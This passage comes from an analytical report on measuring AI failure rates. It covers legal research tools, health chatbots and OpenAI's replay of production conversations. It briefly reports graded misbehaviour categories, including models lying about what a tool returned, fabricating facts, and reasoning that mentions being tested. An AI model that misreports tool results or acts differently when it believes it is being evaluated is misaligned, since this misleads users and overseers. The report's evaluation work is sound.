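|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 | 17% | 12% to 23% | 18% | 65% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 | 17% | 12% to 23% | 63% | 20% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 | 33% | 26% to 40% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 43% | 36% to 50% | 8% | 49% |

The intervals are calculated as if the queries were drawn independently from a larger set of similar ones. They are narrow enough to show that none of the three products had a hallucination rate close to zero by this definition, and that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI.

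Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI usually gave no complete answer, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. Among complete responses, it hallucinated in 46%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 47% for GPT-4. As in NewsGuard's audits, the ranking depends on how the tester counts responses that don't answer the question.

Longer answers are also more likely to fail when a single false statement makes the whole response a failure. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, its failure rate would have been about 31% instead of 21%. Length could explain some of the gap between the two tools, but probably less than half.

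The causes of the hallucinations differed too. The researchers linked 47% of those from Lexis+ AI to poor retrieval, in which the search missed the best sources. For Westlaw, they linked 20% to poor retrieval and 61% to reasoning errors. Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases but misread them, in several instances stating the opposite of what a court had decided.

### Testing the wrong Thomson Reuters product

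The study's first version, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches a library of guides, checklists and templates, not the full body of cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the objections. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used the tool for something it wasn't meant to do. The study also quoted the "nearly zero" remark against Ask Practical Law AI, although Dahn, the executive quoted, had been talking about the Westlaw tool. In the same interview he went on to mention made-up case names and statutes, a narrower category than the one the researchers measured.

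The objection was a fair criticism of the product comparison. When a law firm's technology specialist put one of the study's example questions to the Westlaw tool, it corrected a false premise that Ask Practical Law AI had accepted. But the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool.

Thomson Reuters then gave Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) access to the Westlaw tool. They ran the queries on it between 23 and 27 May and added the results to a revised preprint that June. The Westlaw tool, which Thomson Reuters had called the right one for the job, was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. Unlike LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters knew about this round of testing in advance, yet the Westlaw tool still had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

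LexisNexis objected instead that the test predated a new version it released in late April. The researchers agreed that their results did not cover that version.

### Were the queries unlike customers' work?

In a post replying to the revised study for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the company's own tests found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and suggested that the researchers had included types of questions the company rarely or never saw. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. This procedure is sound, but Dahn doesn't give the questions, the exact counts or the standard for an accurate answer.

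The composition of the query set allows a check on his explanation. These are the results for the Westlaw tool:

| Kind of query | Queries | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 27 (34%) | 17 (21%) | 36 (45%) |
| Specific to place or time | 70 | 29 (41%) | 10 (14%) | 31 (44%) |
| False premise | 22 | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 16 (73%) |
| Factual recall | 30 | 5 (17%) | 23 (77%) | 2 (7%) |

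The false-premise and factual-recall questions, a quarter of the set, least resemble a lawyer's daily work. Leaving them out raises the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%, with an interval from 30% to 46%. Accuracy rises only from 42% to 45%, because the tool handled most of the false premises well, while its answers to the factual-recall questions were mostly incomplete. On some of the plainest questions, which asked for well-established legal rules, the Westlaw tool hallucinated in 9 of 20 responses and Lexis+ AI in none.

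The tool's accuracy was highest on questions with false premises, at 73%, so no mix of the four kinds of question would get it to 90% either. The researchers also divided the queries into 15 smaller tasks, and the tool was accurate more than 70% of the time on only one of them, which consisted of two questions about a fictional judge.

Both figures could still have been reported honestly. Customers' questions may be easier than the researchers' questions of the same kind, since the researchers meant theirs to be challenging. Thomson Reuters may also have passed answers that the researchers failed for a minor false statement or a poor reference. If 10% of the Westlaw answers were wrong in substance and another 23% had only smaller faults, Thomson Reuters could report 90% accuracy and the researchers a 33% hallucination rate. The study doesn't publish how many answers had each kind of fault,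 so readers can't tell whether this explains the gap.

Dahn was right that 33% isn't a rate for ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues say so themselves, and add that only the vendors know what customers ask. By August 2024, customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions. At the company's own accuracy rate, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

### A benchmark that vendors could leave

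Thomson Reuters and the researchers both called for independent benchmarks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, produced two legal reports in 2025, testing only products whose makers agreed. The first, in February, covered tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents. Vals AI left legal research for a separate report.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), published in October, reports results for three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and for ChatGPT. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major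 vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The rules let any vendor withdraw before publication.

Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers, and the vendors didn't see them. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Lawyers from one American firm answered the same questions without generative AI, giving the test a human baseline, which the EBU's study lacked.

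| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

Vals AI also scored how authoritative the cited sources were. The specialist tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. In the overall score, which gave accuracy half the weight, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score near 80% could be as large as 5.5 points, so the order of the four products means little. Their lead over the lawyers is more reliable, because a nine-point gap would slightly exceed the largest margin of error for the difference, about 8.4 points, even if the two sets of scores were independent. But these margins account only for the choice of questions, and lawyers at another firm might have done better or worse.

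The marking also affected the lawyers' score, which served as the baseline. The lawyers scored zero on fewer answers than the AI products did, but lost more marks for leaving things out. Vals AI thinks this is because lawyers tend to write short, direct answers. A client who wanted a short answer might have preferred the lawyers' work, although they took about 23 minutes per question and the AI products took seconds or minutes.

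### How withdrawal raises the average

Suppose that five vendors enter a benchmark and their tools score 82%, 80%, 78%, 66% and 54%. The average is 72%. The two weakest withdraw, and the published average becomes

$$\frac{82 + 80 + 78}{3} = 80\%$$

Nobody has changed a score or cheated, but a reader who takes 80% as typical of the market is 8 points too optimistic.

Vendors' withdrawals can make the published scores misleading even when all the tools are equally good. If every tool would get 75% of all possible questions right, luck alone would scatter their scores on a 200-question test with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If every vendor that scored below 75% then withdrew, the published scores would average about 77.4%. In a second round, the same tools' scores would tend to fall back towards 75%, which might look like a decline in quality.

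Choosing not to enter the benchmark has the same effect as withdrawing from it if vendors with weak tools are more likely to stay out, and a rule against withdrawing wouldn't prevent that.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether this happened in October 2025. A large vendor with a good tool may also stay away, because it already has customers and could only lose some by having a score published. The missing results leave the market average very uncertain. The three specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy. The average for all six would be 70% if Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex had averaged 60%, and 85% if they had averaged 90%.

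The first problem doesn't affect the individual scores of the tools that stayed in, and a buyer can use them to choose between Alexi and Midpage. Vendors can also use them in marketing. On the day the report came out, Alexi (2025) published a post that advertised its results as independent validation and pointed out that many well-known companies hadn't taken part. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer.

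### What the two tests can be compared on

Westlaw's 42% accuracy in 2024 and Alexi's 80% in 2025 don't show that legal AI nearly doubled its accuracy, because the two figures measure different things. The Stanford figure for Westlaw is the share of responses that were accurate, with no partial credit. The Vals AI figure for Alexi is an average of marks that include partial credit, so it doesn't imply that 20% of answers failed. A score of 80% could mean that one answer in five was worthless, or that every answer had a fault that lost it a fifth of the marks.

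The two tests have no specialist product in common. OpenAI is the only company in both, but the Stanford researchers used GPT-4 without any search, while Vals AI used a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. Vals AI also specified which kind of source each product should search, such as federal case law, which removed one of the difficulties that had led to errors in 2024.

Comparisons within each test are much safer. Lexis+ AI did better than the Westlaw tool on the same 202 queries, and ChatGPT matched the specialist tools for accuracy on the same 200 questions. The Vals AI questions were probably closer to lawyers' ordinary work, because law firms wrote them to reflect it. The Stanford test covered two market leaders without needing their consent, but it had no human baseline, so it can't show whether a lawyer would have made fewer errors.

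### Newer evidence

More recent tests mostly cover general models. LegalBench is a public benchmark of legal reasoning from which the Stanford researchers took 20 of their queries word for word. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5 first, at 88.6%, with the next two models within 0.3 points. Most LegalBench tasks give the model the text to analyse, so a high score is weak evidence that a research tool will find the right case.

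Harder or more practical tasks still separate the models. Percipient's *New Study* (2026), a press release from a company that helps law firms assess AI, reports that nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but that models were up to 37 points apart on analysing insurance cover. The models also varied in how well they avoided inventing legal authority. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) described a test of 23 models on ordinary people's legal problems, again by Vals AI, with NextLadder Ventures. The models explained the law better than they directed users to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria.

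Court filings give some evidence from real use. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) gives a count of more than 729 reported cases in which lawyers had filed invented authorities. The count has no denominator, so it does not give a failure rate. It could rise because tools got worse, more lawyers used them or judges got better at checking, and it leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing.

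None of these newer figures is a failure rate for the current Lexis or Westlaw research tools. Magesh and colleagues did not publish a random half of their 202 queries, so that later testers could use them on models that hadn't seen them. This keeps those queries out of training data taken from the public web, but the vendors received all 202 when the researchers pasted them into the tools.

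## Health questions: exams, stress tests and real users

The tests of legal tools measured the quality of answers, but not what lawyers did after reading them. Health researchers have also measured how well people do with a model's help. In one experiment, three language models working alone named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases, but people who used the same models for help did so in less than 35%. Failure rates in other studies of health advice range from zero to more than 80%, partly because researchers asked different questions and marked the answers differently.

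OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes a survey of about 5,600 American adults in which one in four used chatbots for health information. Of those users, 14% said they had skipped seeing a doctor or other provider because of information or advice from AI.

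University and hospital researchers ran the three main studies in this section, so the tests were independent of the developers, but they were mostly not covert. One team questioned public chatbots, another tested most of its models through APIs, and the third built a chat page for volunteers who knew they were in a study.

### Exam questions and HealthBench

Researchers first tested language models' medical knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, which are easy to obtain and score. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe the models' scores as nearly perfect. The pass mark for people is about 60%. The exams can't show which leading model is better when all of them score close to 100%, and they don't test whether a model can get the facts from a worried patient.

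OpenAI's HealthBench uses open-ended conversations instead. A grader checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that earn or lose points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100 for two of the company's models:

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
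| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Astra scores 37 on one version of HealthBench and 96 on another. OpenAI thinks scores on the original version are close to the highest that the benchmark's noise allows, and recommends the Professional version, which covers clinicians' work, for measuring further progress.

These scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the correction, so

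$$68.2 - 1.47 \times \frac{3{,}185 - 2{,}000}{500} = 64.7$$

The older GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points, which widened Astra's lead over it from 11 points to about 13.

A score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35% of Astra's answers were bad, because a sound but brief answer can miss many of the points in a rubric, as the lawyers' short answers did in the Vals AI test. According to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, answers written by physicians scored 43.7, compared with 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but this doesn't imply that physicians fail their patients 56% of the time. OpenAI also chose difficult material. Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* reports that the company increased the share of hard cases about 3.5-fold and that a third of the examples are adversarial.

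An independent score is no easier to convert into a failure rate. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 58, on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, but medical and health knowledge makes up only a quarter of that score. The rest comes from tests of skills such as using software and reasoning over long documents.

### Questions written to invite bad advice

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). They judged 124 of the 250 answers problematic (49.6%), including 49 that were highly problematic (19.6%). *BMJ Open* published the study in April 2026.

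An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. This standard is broad because it includes ineffective treatments that may not injure anyone, such as a supplement that only wastes money. The experts also looked for false balance, in which an answer presents a settled question as an open debate.

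The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous. If it meant "highly problematic" by "dangerous", the correct figure is one in five of all answers, or two in five of the problematic ones.

The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that it has some, like the leading prompts in NewsGuard's audits. Others were neutral, such as whether hepatitis B vaccines are effective. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* includes the researchers' warning that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 49.6% failure rate is therefore conditional on difficult subjects and some loaded questions.

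This rate also comes from old versions of the chatbots, including Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 and a version of ChatGPT from November 2022 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*).

Open questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed questions, which had a limited set of possible answers, often with one correct choice. Assuming that half of the questions were open, 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones.

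Some of that difference could come from length alone, as with the Westlaw tool's long answers. If each item in a list had the same 7.2% chance of being highly problematic as a closed answer, a list of five would contain at least one such item

$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^5 \approx 31\%$$

of the time, almost exactly the rate for open questions. The real lists varied in length and their errors weren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Even if length explains the difference, users still get the bad item, so the higher rate is the relevant one for people who ask open questions.

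If the 250 answers were independent, the 95% interval around 49.6% would run from 43% to 56%. But all five chatbots answered the same 50 questions, and if they had always failed on the same ones, the interval would run from about 35% to 64%.

The study can't rank the chatbots reliably either. BMJ Group's press release describes 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic, but ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. ScienceAlert's version fits the totals, since it leaves a plausible average of 44% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The exact confidence interval for Grok is 43% to 72%, which includes all of these rates.

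### More ordinary questions

Studies with less loaded questions have found lower rates of dangerous advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who tested four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test of five chatbots on 30 consumer questions about mouth ulcers. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer products, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on information about a wrist injury.

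| Questions | Problematic or inaccurate | Highly problematic, unsafe or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects prone to misinformation (*BMJ Open*) | 50% | 20% |
| Patients' requests for advice | 22% to 43%, depending on the chatbot | 5% to 13% |
| Mouth ulcers | Not comparable | 11% (16 of 150) |
| Wrist injury | 18% (8 of 44) | 0% (0 of 44) |

The rows don't show a trend over time, because the subjects and standards changed along with the models. For example, a chatbot has fewer chances to give deadly advice about a wrist injury than about an infant's illness. The editorial on AI-generated health advice describes a study, apparently the one by Draelos and colleagues, in which a chatbot recommended giving infants water, which can be dangerous for them.

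None of the 44 answers about the wrist injury gave harmful advice, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If the answers were independent, the one-sided upper limit on that rate would be 6.6%. But they came from only 11 questions, and if all four chatbots always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 24%.

The mouth ulcer study is stronger on grading. Before the reviewers discussed their differences, their agreement on safety was 0.86 on a version of kappa for several graders. The unsafe rate still depended on which problems counted, and would fall from 11% to 7% without five minor problems that the researchers had classified afterwards.

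### One wrong option and no credit

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went from a patient's symptoms through tests and diagnosis to treatment. Early on, the model gave a *differential diagnosis*, the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms so far. After receiving more results, it gave a final diagnosis. The researchers ran every case three times on each model and collected 16,254 answers.

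Failure rates for differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. They were lowest for final diagnosis, which the models usually got right. Overall accuracy on the five kinds of question was between 81% and 90%, although The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time".

Both numbers can come from the same answers because of the scoring rule. The questions asked the model to select every option that applied. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included all the correct options and none of the incorrect ones. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a question with *k* options fully right is *a*ᵏ. For a model that is right about 85% of the options:

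| Options to judge | Fully correct | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |

A model has more ways to lose the whole mark on a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible illnesses, than on a final diagnosis, which is often a single illness.

In a regression that allowed for differences between questions, the models' accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. This is a serious weakness, which Rao and colleagues attribute to models settling on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. But the all-or-nothing rule probably made a moderate gap look very large.

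Whether the rule is too strict depends on the mistake. It counts an answer as a complete failure if it leaves a heart attack off the list, which could kill someone, or if it adds an unlikely but harmless condition, which might take a few minutes of a doctor's time. Rao and colleagues didn't give the cases to doctors, so their study can't show how many doctors would have failed under the same rule.

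The researchers also proposed a new summary score. They plotted a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question along the spokes of a radar chart, joined the points, and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are *r*₁ to *r*₅, the score is

$$\frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

A model with 85% accuracy on everything scores 0.72, because the formula then squares its accuracy. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64. Rao and colleagues argue that the score shows uneven performance that an average can miss. It does spread the models further apart, but most of the extra spread could come from the squaring, since squaring the overall accuracies of 81% and 90% gives 0.66 and 0.81. The new score also ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

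The order of the spokes also affects the score, although it has no medical meaning. A model with perfect accuracy on three kinds of question and 50% on the other two would score 0.65 if the two weak spokes were neighbours and 0.60 if they weren't.

One medical student marked each answer using the manual's answer key. The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning mode, so the rates are for models without tools that might have helped. The cases are public, though, and some models may have seen them in training.

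### People with a chatbot to help them

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when the person with the medical problem asks the questions. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them written scenarios to act out, somewhat like the actors who visit doctors as standardised patients. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that influenced their choice.

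Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses, with at most two from any participant.

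For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
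| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The researchers found no significant difference between participants with and without a model in how well they chose a course of action. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on such a difference is about 6 points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

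Unlike GAO's test, this study used a control group to measure how people do without the chatbot. More than half of the participants with a chatbot chose the wrong course of action, but so did more than half of those without one, so most of those failures aren't evidence that the chatbot made anyone worse off.

The gap between models and users was much larger for naming conditions (about 60 points) than for choosing what to do (about 12 points), partly because of the scoring. An answer passed if it contained at least one condition from the doctors' list, even if everything else in it was wrong. A model that lists several possibilities can pass easily, while participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A list with three of four correct diagnoses and one incorrect one would pass under the rule that Bean and colleagues used but fail under the one that Rao and colleagues used.

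### Where the conversations went wrong

Performance fell at two stages. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Even when a model had mentioned one, participants included a relevant condition in their final answer at most about half the time.

Missing information explains some of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out facts the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Several participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations.

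The models made errors of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the worst inconsistency, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

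The second loss came when participants chose between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions. One participant said they trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident". A user can therefore end up with a wrong answer even when the model has mentioned the right one, and a test of the model alone would count that as a success.

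### Why simulated patients gave the wrong picture

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted the result. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark based on exams, that matched the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

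The researchers also replaced the participants with language models instructed to act as patients and ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of the 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57%, both well above the human results.

The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people found hard, so a tester could not correct its results by subtracting a fixed number of points. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation matched a 10-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where the simulation had essentially no predictive value.

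Simulated patients varied much less than real participants. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong, so ten such conversations contain little more information than one. Real participants forgot symptoms, asked leading questions and ignored good advice in different ways. A language model that has just read the scenario probably passes on the symptoms more completely than a person does.

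OpenAI also uses simulated users to test how GPT-6 Astra handles long conversations about mental health and self-harm. It makes them adversarial and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Simulated users can still be good for finding weaknesses, since that doesn't require them to behave like the public. But the results from Bean and colleagues are a reason to distrust simulations for estimating how often real users come to harm.

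### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The models in the experiment are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would also do better. The higher HealthBench scores, the tests by Rao and colleagues and the wrist injury study don't show whether they do, because none of them measured what a patient decided to do.

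Companies have worked on some of the problems seen in the conversations. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians, partly to make its models recognise uncertainty and ask more follow-up questions, and that Meta used over 1,000 physicians to help prepare training data. Follow-up questions should help when a user leaves out an important symptom, but they would do less for a user who is given the right answer and chooses another. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and users still adopted it only half the time, they would name a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, roughly the same as the control group without a model.

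## OpenAI's comparison of tests with production traffic

GAO, CCDH and the broadcasters could count failures on the prompts they sent, but only a developer can see how often its chatbot fails in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed old production conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would fail, then compared the forecasts with the rates measured after release. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, most forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. But on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better than assuming that the rates would not change.

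### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Use a model to search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
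4. Fix the grading instructions for each category of failure and grade the new answers. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, draw a sample of the new model's real conversations and grade them with the same instructions.

The simulated patients in the health experiment described their symptoms too neatly. Replayed conversations avoid this problem because the messages were written by real people, who forget and misunderstand things. But the replay stops after one new answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to it.

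Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, over two weeks in March. The study covers only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or effects on the user, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Eight concern misleading or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The remaining category is whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested.

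### How often GPT-5.4 failed in use

OpenAI also publishes scores on a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, made from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 categories, so for these one can compare a published score, a forecast and a measured rate for the same model:

| GPT-5.4 | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Measured per 100,000 answers |
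|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts but in 0.063% of real answers, a rate about 330 times lower. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and 1,200 for graphic violence, so dividing every benchmark score by the same number wouldn't give the failure rates in real use. In the two categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark, it still failed in real use. OpenAI warns in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, that error rates on these prompts don't represent average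 traffic.

The measured rates for all 20 categories add up to 1.4%. One answer can fall into several categories, so the grader flagged at most 1.4% of GPT-5.4's answers. The remaining answers can still contain errors. The most common category, "fabricated facts" (322 per 100,000), covers only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. If the model gives a wrong date and its reasoning doesn't indicate that the date is wrong, the error doesn't count in this category and may not count in any other. The 1.4% therefore isn't comparable with the 17% of answers in which the EBU's journalists found significant factual errors.

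The self-harm rate allows a better comparison. Multiplying CCDH's failure rate by OpenAI's estimate of how many messages show suicidal thoughts gave one harmful answer in 3,800 messages, or one in 56,000 on more cautious assumptions. GPT-5, which was in use when OpenAI published that estimate, had a measured rate between the two, at 5.6 per 100,000 answers, or about one in 18,000. However, CCDH tested an older model and used a broader definition of harm.

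These rates are precise compared with those from outside tests, but the rarest ones are still based on few cases. If the self-harm rate for GPT-5.4 comes from all 700,000 conversations, with one graded answer in each, it corresponds to about 26 failures. The exact 95% confidence interval would then be 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues looked at nine categories across three launches, which gave 27 possible changes. In 13 of these, the measured rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

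The two methods disagreed on five changes, and the replay was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed a single benchmark prompt, so the benchmark predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and the benchmark on 7. The replay has a real advantage on extremism, because a benchmark that every model passes can't detect a change, but the results don't show that the benchmark's other predictions are little better than chance.

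The replay's predictions were right for 8 of the 14 smaller changes, and the benchmark's for 9. Smaller changes matter less, and some may be noise. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer can't tell which predictions the 92% accuracy applies to. Over all 27 changes, the replay's predictions were right for 74% and the benchmark's for 59%. When the researchers included the categories that the benchmark doesn't cover, the replay's predictions were right for 84% of the large changes.

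### A forecast of no change

The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories at three launches), the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

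A correlation as high as 0.91 is fairly easy to get, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.2 lied about its work far more often than it promoted extremism, so one can guess that GPT-5.4 will too. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the replay has a correlation of 0.88, and simply repeating GPT-5.2's measured rates gives 0.87. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

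The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would beat a forecast of no change, but the result did not support it. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.66.

The score they used measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. For a rare failure with real rate *θ* and forecast *p*, the penalty per answer, beyond what a perfect forecast would get, is approximately

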